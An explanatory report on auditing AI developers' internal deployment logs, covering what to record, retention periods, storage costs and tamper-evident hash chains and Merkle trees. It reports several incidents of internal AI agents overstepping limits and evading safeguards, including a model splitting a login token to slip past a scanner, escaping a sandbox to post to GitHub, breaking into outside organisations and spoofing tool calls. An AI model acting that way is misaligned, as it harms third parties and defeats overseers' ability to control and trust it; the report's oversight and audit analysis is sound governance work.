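# Auditing AI developers' internal deployment logs and who should hold the records

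## What internal deployment records are and why outsiders want to audit them

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that developed it, for work such as coding, research or testing, whether or not the model is ever released. OpenAI and Anthropic both do much of their own engineering this way, often with models that nobody outside can use yet. Deployment records are any stored evidence of this work: the text a model read and wrote, the logs of the machines it worked on, the permissions staff gave it, and the incident files staff opened when something went wrong. Auditors use these records to establish what the models did, whether anyone broke the rules, and whether the company's statements about the work are true. Usually the company makes the records, stores them and chooses which ones an outsider sees.

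Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, count only systems available exclusively to the developing organisation. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this excludes models that do safety-critical work inside a company but are also sold outside it. Under the exclusive definition, an agent with write access to the training code would fall outside an audit's scope on the day its model went on sale, even though its access had not changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes "research", which means training, testing and using models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), from "internal deployment", which means employees using them for practical work. The broad definition above covers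 both. Testing has to be included because the best-known accident of 2026, the July attack by OpenAI's models on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, began during a test of hacking skills, as the news site Transformer recounts in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

### A coding agent's working day

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer asks an agent to find out why a nightly data-processing job has become so slow. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. This one is unreleased, but it could realistically have broad access. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's employees can give internally deployed models access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

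The transcript begins when the engineer types her request at 9.05. A transcript is the stored sequence of one agent's instructions, reasoning text, tool calls and results. The reasoning text, or chain of thought, is what the model writes before it acts or answers. A tool call is one action the agent requests from outside software, such as running a command or opening a file, and this agent has made three hundred of them by mid-morning.

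The program that runs those commands keeps its own log, with the time, exact command and outcome of each call. Most of this tool-call log duplicates the transcript, which makes it useful for checking the agent's reports. If the agent reports at 10.20 that all the tests passed, and the log shows no test run around that time, an auditor has reason to investigate.

At 11.00 the agent downloads a software package and opens a second code repository. The company's network equipment logs the address and the amount of data, and the system that checks credentials logs which key opened the repository. These network and access logs do not show why the agent acted, but the agent does not write them, so it cannot keep an action out of them just by not mentioning it.

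The agent proposes changing a setting that other teams' jobs depend on, and company rules require a person to approve the change. A colleague reads a summary and clicks yes. That approval is also a record, but it is almost useless without details. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from OWASP, a software-security body, that calls for recording the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the decision. If the record contains only the word "approved", an auditor cannot tell whether the colleague saw the command that ran.

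At 15.40 a storage folder has disappeared, and the agent starts logging in to other employees' machines to look for it. An automated monitor pauses the session. The engineer on call describes what happened in an incident ticket, grades it as low severity and lets the agent continue.

That last episode is partly based on a real incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that noticed a missing resource, connected to other machines under its owner's name, and then tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI had replayed earlier internal sessions to test a new monitor, and this was among the incidents the monitor missed. Had it happened during ordinary use, there might have been no ticket, and an auditor who asked for the incident files would have found nothing, because the evidence would have been in the transcript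 and the access log.

### Audits, tests and live monitoring

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The paper distinguishes evaluation, which measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation running it, from verification, which confirms or refutes a specific claim. An audit can include both. Auditing deployment records is the part of an audit that works from stored evidence.

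At the invented company, the auditor would want to know whether the agent read anything on the colleagues' machines before the monitor stopped it, and whether the man who clicked yes had the authority to do so. She would also compare the records with the company's public statements. OpenAI, for instance, said in November 2026 that it monitors "all internal deployments that use tools". An auditor can test such a claim by sampling sessions from the access logs and checking that each has a record from the monitor.

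The value of her answers depends on the records' completeness and integrity. Completeness is the share of the relevant activity that the records capture. A record has integrity if nobody has changed or removed it since its creation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires a claim that a company logs every external action to be backed by a comparison of the log, in both directions, with an independent record that every such action has to reach. The network log could serve as that second record if no traffic can bypass it.

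Testing a model is different because the tester makes up the situation. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes the usual forms: evaluators give the model harmful requests and see whether it refuses, and "red teams" try to trick it past its safeguards. The results show only what the model does under the conditions somebody thought to set up. When OpenAI let staff use the long-running model mentioned above, a scanner in one session blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them at the moment of use. OpenAI reported that its existing tests had not captured such behaviour, and that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence would never be approved. This is a reason to keep whole transcripts, since a list of blocked actions would show the scanner's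 block but not the workaround.

Live monitoring uses much of the same material as an audit, but it takes place while the work is still going on, and its purpose is to stop harm. At OpenAI, probes inspect a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If a model has likely violated a critical security boundary, the teams responsible should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

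A monitor working at that speed will miss things, and stored records give investigators a second chance to find them. In late July 2026 Anthropic reviewed its own transcripts and discovered that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during tests on machines that should have had no internet connection. The earliest cases dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, writes Brinsa (2026) in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*. European law also treats record-keeping and monitoring separately. *Agentic process evidence* points out that one article of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, while another requires that people can effectively oversee them. A company could therefore meet the logging requirement without anyone monitoring the system.

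### Who writes, stores, reads and publishes

An audit of internal deployment records can involve several parties. The developer builds the model and deploys it. An internal auditor is an employee of the developer who reviews colleagues' work. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because the results rarely leave the company. An outside auditor comes from another organisation. One kind, the embedded evaluator, works inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee. A regulator acts under powers granted by law. The custodian physically stores the records and controls who can read, copy or delete them. The custodian is nearly always the developer at present, but it could be another company or a central body, meaning a single public or private organisation that receives records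 from several developers.

People who call for "access to the logs" often treat four questions as one: who writes the records, who stores them, who may read them, and who may publish from them. The answers can differ, since a developer could write records that somebody else stores, and an auditor's contract could let her read all the records but not publish from them.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot run by METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, but they had a redaction right, a developer's contractual power to remove information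 from an auditor's public report, over any non-public material about themselves. METR could therefore read a good deal and publish some of it, while the companies kept the underlying records. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not ones that could withstand serious countermeasures.

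### Why the question became pressing

In April 2025 Stix and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Apollo Research, wrote that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". The most advanced AI systems exist first inside the companies that build them. They argued that because AI researchers are the scarcest labour in those companies, a company that automates research pulls ahead and can then automate more of it. Such a company also has a reason to sell less, because a model on the market helps its rivals too. The best systems might therefore be used only inside the company, where outsiders can't see them. Stix and colleagues most feared that a system doing AI research would covertly pursue its own goals, and that a company would accumulate power without anyone noticing. Much of this was forecast, and they conceded that outsiders knew little about internal use. They found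 no public evidence either way on whether companies were applying such systems with minimal scrutiny.

Some of that evidence is now available. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic began using its model Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, with no plan for general release. The stated reason was the danger of its hacking abilities. Stix and colleagues had stressed a commercial motive instead, but the effect on outside scrutiny is similar. In November the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber relayed an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that both Anthropic and OpenAI have systems far more advanced than their public ones, and that people in the companies and the research community have discussed keeping future models for internal use only (*Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları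 çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip*).

These models do a large amount of work, though every figure comes from the companies. Transformer reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80% of its internal code, and that OpenAI said in July that the share of computing power it devotes to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. Half a year earlier, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cited a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. The two Anthropic figures are compatible, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they count the same things.

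Kwon and Casper also explain why this ignorance persists. A model in internal use doesn't generate the complaints, press coverage and independent research that a product on the market does, regardless of its maker's wishes. Yet the internal version is often riskier, because companies run "helpful-only" variants that comply with any request and can grant internal systems powers no customer gets, such as launching training runs.

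The incidents of 2026 fit that description. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and announced it on the 16th, days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. In that case the victim noticed. In the others, the public depended on the developer:

- OpenAI's long-running model, under instructions to post its results only to Slack, spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and put them on the public site GitHub. OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks later, by Transformer's count.
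- Anthropic's three break-ins came to light through Anthropic's own search of its transcripts.
- In September a model in training at OpenAI used a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. The company's monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, Business Today reports, on OpenAI's account.

The law adds little. California's SB 53, the only state law on the subject in force in July 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of their internal-use risks, normally every three months. Transformer found only one adviser assigned to review these summaries. They do not include the underlying evaluation data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for independent verification. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but they will cover only whether a company follows its own safety plan.

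The developer therefore holds the records and has the most to lose from them. A transcript can show that a developer broke its own policy or misled the public, and with the US Federal Trade Commission now investigating the industry, Brinsa expects safety statements and incident logs to serve as legal evidence. The developer also decides what to log, how long to keep it and what to hand over. It has some legitimate reasons to want that control. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that details of internal use could expose trade secrets, or help attackers and misbehaving models get around safeguards. Developers also sometimes disclose bad news voluntarily. OpenAI withdrew its long-running model, and later wrote about it, without any legal duty to do either. But an outsider who sees only what a company chooses to release cannot distinguish a company that found two incidents and published both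 from one that found twenty and published two.

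## Deciding what to record and how long to keep it

A developer can only hand over records that it made and kept. Engineers usually decide what to log and how long to keep it well before an auditor arrives. They log what helps them fix bugs and delete what fills the disk. As a result, according to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), investigators usually have to piece together what was running after an incident from experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

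They propose a single chronological record of both human decisions and technical events. Every entry has the same few core fields: an identifier, the time, the system and actor involved, the kind of event, and the model, dataset and deployment it concerns. They built a small demonstration library and worked through two scenarios, a bank's mortgage chatbot and a hospital's note-writing assistant, so the design is unproven on tens of thousands of agents. The core fields can also be used for internal deployment if the developer adds much more detail about what the agents did.

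### Six layers of record

| Layer | What to store | What an auditor cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Exact version, including fine-tuned variants; standing instructions; available tools; which safeguards were on | Was this the model the company tested, with the safeguards it claims to use? |
| Instructions and reasoning | The task as typed, later messages, documents the agent read, the full chain of thought including abandoned plans | Did a person ask for this, or did the agent come up with it? |
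| Tool calls and results | Exact command or request, its output, any error, the time | Did the agent do what it reported doing? |
| Identity and permissions | An identifier for each agent, the agent that started it, the person it works for, its credentials and their limits | Who or what acted, and had anybody allowed it? |
| Infrastructure events | Network connections, logins, file access, jobs started, changes to the logging itself | Did anything happen that the transcript leaves out? |
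| Human decisions | Approvals, refusals, overrides and exceptions, with the person's name, reasons and what they saw | Did somebody with authority accept the risk, and did they understand it? |

Internal deployment logs should be required to record both the model requested and the model that answered. A request for a model by its general name can go to any of several dated versions, and a developer may have many unreleased versions in use at once, some of them without safeguards. The log format in *Agentic process evidence* has separate fields for the two models but makes both optional, although it requires the name of the harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. Ojewale and colleagues say logs need not preserve every low-level setting, only enough to tell whether a change in configuration explains a change in behaviour. That seems right for most settings,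 but the record must always show whether a safeguard was on.

Records of tool results should come from the tool, because an auditor who has only the agent's own transcript can't spot a faked command. *Agentic process evidence* cites an independent review of the Hugging Face attack that found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Identifying who took an action is complicated because agents use their owners' credentials and start other agents, some of which exist for only a few minutes. In the OpenAI incident described in section 1, the model connected to other machines under the name of its owner, an engineer, so a login record with only that name would point to the engineer. Each agent therefore needs its own identifier, recorded next to the name of the person it is working for.

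Overrides are probably the human decisions most likely to go unrecorded. The engineer on call who let the invented agent continue at 15.40 may not have thought of herself as approving anything. Ojewale and colleagues have a separate type of entry for departures from the normal controls, called a risk waiver, which records the person responsible, the reason, what the exception applies to and when it ends. It would be hard for the engineer to fill in those fields without thinking about her decision.

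Their advice on privacy is harder to apply here. They want logs to favour metadata (who, when, which model) over raw text, with redacted summaries that point to fuller logs under tighter access. That makes sense for a bank's customers, but for internal agents the raw text has to be kept. No summary would have shown OpenAI's model splitting a login token in two to get it past a scanner, unless the summariser was already looking for that. The fuller log also has to last at least as long as the summary that points to it.

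### Listing every route to a model

An auditor can see a blank field in a log, but if a whole way of using a model is never logged, the log will still look complete.

*AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), a summary of an Anthropic risk report, describes how a classifier meant to block conversations posing biological risks never ran on the system that collects feedback from contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The lapse affected about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. A setting intended for internal tests had turned off the blocking and, by accident, the log of flagged conversations. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February 2026, had not covered the contractor system. Anyone who checked the flag log would have found no flags, whether or not there had been misuse.

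Anthropic had kept the conversations themselves, so it could run a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, over them. People then read 62 high-risk conversations that had not come from red teams and found no misuse that had given an attacker usable help.

Most of the 2026 incidents also occurred outside ordinary staff use. The Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three break-ins and OpenAI's September incident all happened in tests or training, so a log that covered only the coding assistant on employees' laptops would have contained none of them. Training is especially easy to overlook. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and receives a score for each. Once an attempt has been scored, engineers have little reason of their own to keep the transcript.

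How should a developer find its routes? If it asks each team, it will get the routes people remember. It is better to start from what every route needs, namely a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and chips to run it on. Every account that can read the weights, and every job that loads them, should match an entry on the list. The list will probably include:

- the coding tools and chat windows that staff use every day
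- training runs in which the model uses tools
- evaluations, including those that outside testers run on company machines
- notebooks and scripts in which a researcher loads a saved version of the model directly
- contractors' feedback systems
- models that monitor other models

Each entry needs to list an owner, the model versions in use, the tools and networks they can reach, which of the six layers are recorded, how long those records are kept, and any setting that can turn off logging.

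*Agentic process evidence* describes two main ways to attach a recorder. It can sit inside the harness and read the harness's own events or transcript, or it can act as a proxy on the path that model and tool calls take. A researcher who loads the weights in a notebook can bypass both. The surest fix is to let only jobs on an approved list read the weights. Researchers will find that annoying, and some will need exceptions, which can be recorded as waivers. Ojewale and colleagues also propose recording the organisation's logging and retention policy in the audit trail. If every change to that policy is recorded as an event, turning logging off will at least leave an entry.

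Percentages are also hard to interpret without an inventory. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 that 100% of its research and engineering agents' actions pass through a monitor before they run. The figure covers the company's most-used internal platform, where about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August. It does not show how much work happens on other platforms or how they are monitored, if at all.

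### How much space the records take

Storage is the obvious practical objection, and for text it turns out to be weak. The calculation uses Anthropic's 30,000 agents, a number that Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives as "over 30,000" for the company. Models read and write text in tokens, chunks that average about four characters of English. Assume that each agent writes 50 tokens a second all day, and that a token takes up 4 bytes:

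30,000 agents × 50 tokens × 86,400 seconds ≈ 130 billion tokens a day

130 billion tokens × 4 bytes ≈ 0.52 terabytes a day

That would fit on an ordinary laptop drive. A year of it comes to about 190 terabytes.

The rate of 50 tokens a second is an assumption, but Raj's article allows a rough check. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If that was all of them, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds, and at 50 tokens a second it would have written 4,000 tokens between decisions, which is a lot of text for one command. Either the agents spend much of their time waiting, in which case the real volume is lower, or the billion was a sample.

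The total is a simple product, so doubling any one factor doubles it. What the developer chooses to store matters more than the speed:

| Change to the assumptions | Terabytes a day |
|---|---|
| Agents write only a fifth of the time | 0.1 |
| None | 0.52 |
| Ten times as many agents | 5.2 |
| Also store what agents read, at ten tokens read for each one written | 5.7 |
| Add a 200-kilobyte screenshot every 20 seconds | 26 |
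| Save the whole 100,000-token conversation again every 20 seconds | 52 |

The last row shows an easy mistake to make. A model typically receives the entire conversation again at each step, so a recorder that saves every request in full stores the same text repeatedly. Saving only the new text avoids nearly all of this duplication.

Even the wasteful version, at 52 terabytes a day, is affordable. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, storing a year of the basic text costs under $4,000 a month, and storing a year of the wasteful version costs about $380,000 a month. Backups raise these costs and compression lowers them. Saving all of a model's internal activity would take far more space, about 260,000 terabytes a day if the model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers per token. Developers that run monitors on internal activity can realistically keep the monitors' scores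 and perhaps short extracts around an alarm. Reading half a terabyte of text a day costs far more than storing it, which is a reason to search the text selectively rather than delete it.

### What different retention periods lose

Keeping logs for thirty days is enough to fix most bugs. But the earliest break-ins Anthropic found in July 2026 dated from April, so a thirty-day limit would have lost those records, and a ninety-day limit probably would have too. With a six-month limit, Anthropic could have checked only about the latter half of the contractor conversations. A one-year limit covers the period of an annual audit if the auditor starts on time, but she can't check the previous year's logs when something looks odd.

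Old transcripts also become more useful as the tools for searching them improve. Claude Sonnet 5 could check conversations from before its own release, and OpenAI replayed old sessions to test a new monitor. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that found four models that had reached the open internet. The article also raises a problem with incentives, because duties to report an incident begin when the company knows about it, and a company that deletes its transcripts after a month will know about fewer incidents.

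An agent may write code that stays in use for years. If a developer discovered in 2029 that a model from 2026 had been sabotaging its work, it would want to trace everything the model wrote, including any training code for its successors. *Agentic process evidence* proposes linking each code change to the sessions that produced it, which helps only while records of those sessions exist. The retention period for the smaller records, such as model versions, identities, approvals and the inventory, should therefore start when the model and its code go out of use. Keeping them for five years from then would cost very little. For full transcripts of agents that can use tools, two years seems a sensible minimum, because it gives an auditor the current year and the one before. On the basic assumptions, those transcripts would take up less than 400 terabytes.

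### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most precise retention rules. Article 12 requires logging throughout a high-risk system's lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to keep those logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other law, especially on data protection, can change the period. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that the National Law Review reported in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

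A system used only inside a company can still be high-risk, because under Article 3(11) a company puts a system into service when it supplies it for its own use in the EU. The system must also have a high-risk purpose. The list in Annex III includes screening job applicants and evaluating workers, but not writing code or doing AI research. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. An agent that debugs training code in San Francisco almost certainly falls outside these rules.

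The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, but they apply when a developer places a model on the EU market. Recital 97, which guides interpretation, exempts a company's own model when its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A coding model that helps build a commercial product might not qualify, and that could depend on what "essential" means. The voluntary Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, sets longer retention periods. Signatories keep model documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, and information about serious incidents for at least five. Neither period applies to the transcripts of ordinary internal work.

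New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to keep details of their safety tests for as long as a model was deployed, plus five years. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's SB 53. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published safety document must keep the full text for five years. Neither state specifies how long developers must keep transcripts of their internal agents.

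The law does not require developers to keep most of the records in this section for any length of time unless a lawsuit or an investigation is expected.

### The case for keeping less

Staff privacy is a serious objection to keeping transcripts. A transcript contains whatever the engineer typed, and an agent with access to Slack also copies in messages from colleagues who never used it. Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not become an excuse for watching workers, and they leave open how long to keep the logs. A developer can store names separately from the text, ban the use of transcripts in performance reviews and log everyone who opens one. These measures do little to hide who wrote what in a team of six, because colleagues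 will recognise each other's projects and typing habits.

Trade secrets are a better argument for controlling publication than for deleting records. When METR reported on the pace of Anthropic's research in November 2026, Anthropic redacted many of the details. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that these details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR had already seen sensitive internal data, however, and Anthropic could protect its secrets without destroying the evidence.

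The risk of theft is harder to address. Stored transcripts contain source code, working credentials, descriptions of security holes and raw chains of thought that a rival could use to train its own model. Encryption and separate storage reduce the risk, and deleting old text limits what a thief can take. Software can also remove credentials before the text is saved, but a filter that looks for whole tokens would have missed the token that OpenAI's model split in two.

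These objections support keeping different records for different periods. Sorting records by what the agent was able to do is safer than keeping only flagged transcripts or a random sample. A developer can keep records from a chat assistant with no tools for a short period, but should keep records from an agent that can launch training runs or reach the internet for a long one. The developer knows these permissions in advance, so the rule does not depend on anybody having noticed a problem. In Anthropic's contractor system the flags were off, so keeping only flagged transcripts would have deleted all 133 million conversations. A random sample is useful for estimating how common something is, but it is likely to miss rare events. If an incident leaves traces in three transcripts and the developer keeps a random 1% of all transcripts, the chance that at least one of the three survives is about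 3%.

Lawyers often prefer to keep fewer records, because opponents in litigation can demand whatever exists. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in the New York Times's copyright suit. But Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that documentation lowers a responsible developer's legal risk. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner was liable for going without a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. A court could take a similar view of a company that saved a few thousand dollars a month by not keeping its agents' transcripts. Kierans and colleagues also cite research with judges, attorneys and insurers in the nuclear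 industry, which found that thorough governance documents can significantly reduce liability.

That evidence concerns documents that people write with outside readers in mind, and raw transcripts are less flattering. The argument also works only for a developer that has behaved well. One that suspects its records are damning may still be better off without them, so a voluntary retention policy is least likely to preserve the records an auditor most needs.

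Deletion has legal limits. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to issue a legal hold, an instruction that suspends routine deletion of anything relevant. Rule 37(e) of the US federal court rules allows judges to penalise a party that loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. A developer could use the same mechanism for safety, suspending deletion of the records of the models involved after any serious incident or written request from an auditor. A hold protects only records that still exist when it begins. If a developer deletes transcripts after one month but takes three months to notice an incident, the transcripts from the time of the incident will already be gone.

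## Making later changes to the records detectable

A developer that keeps its transcripts for two years can edit them at any point in that time. In the invented company from section 1, an agent started logging in to colleagues' machines at 15.40, and the engineer on call let it continue. If a regulator started asking questions a month later, a manager with access to the storage could cut those logins out of the transcript, and the shortened file would look normal.

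Cryptographers worked out decades ago how to expose this kind of edit. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of AI agents, traces the method from early work on time-stamping documents to the public logs that now help protect secure websites. With this method, the manager can still change the file, but an auditor can detect the change as long as the company gave an outsider a few bytes of data beforehand.

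### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. A common one, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always give the same hash, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The only practical way to recover the data from a hash is to guess the data, hash the guess and compare the two hashes.

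An auditor who had the transcript's original hash could therefore hash the file again and see whether the two match. But a separate hash for every record would leave the manager free to delete a record and its hash together. A hash chain prevents this by including the previous entry's hash in each calculation:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n* ‖ hash of entry *n* − 1)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. If the manager changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one that entry 501 used. If he updates entry 501 to match, entry 502 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Ojewale and colleagues' demonstration library works this way. Its first entry uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash, and a checking program replays the chain and reports the first mismatch.

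A check can falsely report that an entry was changed if the software doesn't turn the entry into exactly the same bytes every time. This can happen with common text formats, which allow the same entry to have its fields in a different order or its numbers written differently. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this by using a binary format with fixed rules for both.

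### Proving that one record belongs to the log

To check an early entry against the end of a chain, an auditor has to replay everything in between, which could be a billion entries or more. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The log's software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one hash remains. With eight records the tree looks like this:

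```
                  H1-8  (top hash)
              /            \
         H1-4                H5-8
        /    \              /    \
     H1-2    H3-4        H5-6    H7-8
     /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
    H1  H2  H3  H4      H5  H6  H7  H8
```

Suppose the auditor already has the top hash, and the company shows her record 3. To prove that record 3 was in the log, the company sends her three hashes: H4, H1-2 and H5-8. She then does the following:

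1. She hashes record 3 herself to get H3.
2. She joins H3 to H4 and hashes the pair to get H3-4.
3. She joins H1-2 to H3-4 and hashes the pair to get H1-4.
4. She joins H1-4 to H5-8 and hashes the pair. If the result equals the top hash she already has, record 3 was in the log in exactly this form.

She never sees the other seven records. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for one record in a log of about a billion (2³⁰) takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. Working systems may send somewhat more. *Right to History* (2026) cites 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

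The same tree can show that a company has only added to its log. Suppose the auditor received the top hash, H1-4, when the log had four records. After adding four more, the company sends her H5-8 and the new top hash. She joins H1-4 to H5-8, hashes the pair and checks that the result equals the new top hash. If it does, the first four records are still there, unchanged and in the same order. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, calls this a consistency proof and gives a limit of log₂ *n* + 1 hashes, rounded up, for a log of *n* records, which is 31 for a billion records.

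### Why the top hash has to leave the company

A developer that holds the records, the tree and the top hash can still alter a record undetected. It can change record 3, recalculate every hash that depends on it, and present the new top hash as the original. The recalculation is fast. The prototype that Bindschaedler and colleagues built takes about 48 microseconds to add an entry to a chain on an ordinary Apple computer. At that speed, one machine could rebuild a chain of a billion entries in about 13 hours.

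The researchers edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 agent events. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed only those at the last entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash. Adding a Merkle tree for every hundred events exposed those too. But when the researchers wrote a complete alternative history with its own valid hashes, neither the chain nor the tree exposed it at any of the ten positions. Comparing the rewritten history with top hashes they had already stored externally exposed all ten. The log was simulated and the researchers devised the attacks themselves, but real logs should behave the same way because the result follows from the mathematics.

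The developer therefore has to give its top hash to an outsider at fixed intervals. If it does so every hour, a year of top hashes comes to about 280 kilobytes. Each lodged hash should also include the previous one, as in Bindschaedler and colleagues' design:

lodged hash for this hour = H(this hour's top hash ‖ last hour's lodged hash)

If the developer later removes a whole hour of records, the next lodged hash will not fit.

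The interval between hashes determines how long the developer has to rewrite its records undetected. With hourly lodging on the hour, the manager would have had twenty minutes to remove the 15.40 logins. That matters when someone notices an incident at once, but more often the developer finds out much later. Anthropic found the April break-ins only in July, so even weekly hashes would have been lodged long before anyone had a reason to change the records. Lodging hashes more often takes little extra work, so there is little reason to leave a week's gap. The contract has to set the schedule, because a developer could otherwise lodge late after an incident, and somebody has to notice when a hash fails to arrive.

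Bindschaedler and colleagues put the hashes on a public blockchain, a database that many independent computers maintain together. Under their fee assumptions, recording a hash every hour would cost roughly $20 a year on one of the cheaper networks. But they think this is worthwhile mainly when two organisations in a dispute have not agreed on a neutral party in advance. A developer and its auditor already have a contract, so the developer can email the hash to the auditor, and preferably to two or three other organisations.

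### How Certificate Transparency catches a dishonest log

The best working precedent comes from web security. When a browser opens a secure site, it checks a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. Certificate Transparency makes such mistakes visible by putting certificates in public logs built as Merkle trees. *Right to History* says these logs now cover billions of certificates.

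A certificate authority submits each new certificate to a log, and the log's operator returns a signed, dated receipt. Browsers can refuse certificates that lack receipts, which gives authorities a strong reason to submit their certificates. Independent monitors download all new entries, and a site's owner can look for certificates she didn't request. Anyone with a receipt can demand proof that the certificate is in the log. Laurie and colleagues explain that an operator that can't produce this proof has given evidence against itself.

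A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one with a bad certificate to show its victim and one without it to show everybody else. Each log would pass every check when examined alone. Laurie and colleagues admit that their standard does not prevent this "split view". Readers can detect it by comparing the signed top hashes they received, and in *Gossiping in CT*, Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018) proposed three ways to do so. The operator's signatures prove its dishonesty if two top hashes for the same number of records differ, or if the operator can't prove that the later log extends the earlier one.

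In 2016, the Spanish certificate authority Izenpe signed two conflicting log histories, apparently by accident, because it had used the same key for a test log and its public one. Ayer (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, argued that Chrome should drop the log anyway, because otherwise an operator could always escape removal by claiming that one of the histories belonged to a different log. Chrome agreed, and Sleevi (2016), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, announced that it would stop accepting the log at the end of May.

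Another failure shows that an operator cannot change a published hash, even to fix an accidental error. In a log called Yeti 2022, one entry's hash was wrong by a single bit, probably because of a hardware fault, and the operator had already published a top hash that included the error. According to agwa.name's *How CT Logs Fail*, the operator could neither find data to match the wrong hash nor replace the top hash, so the log had to close.

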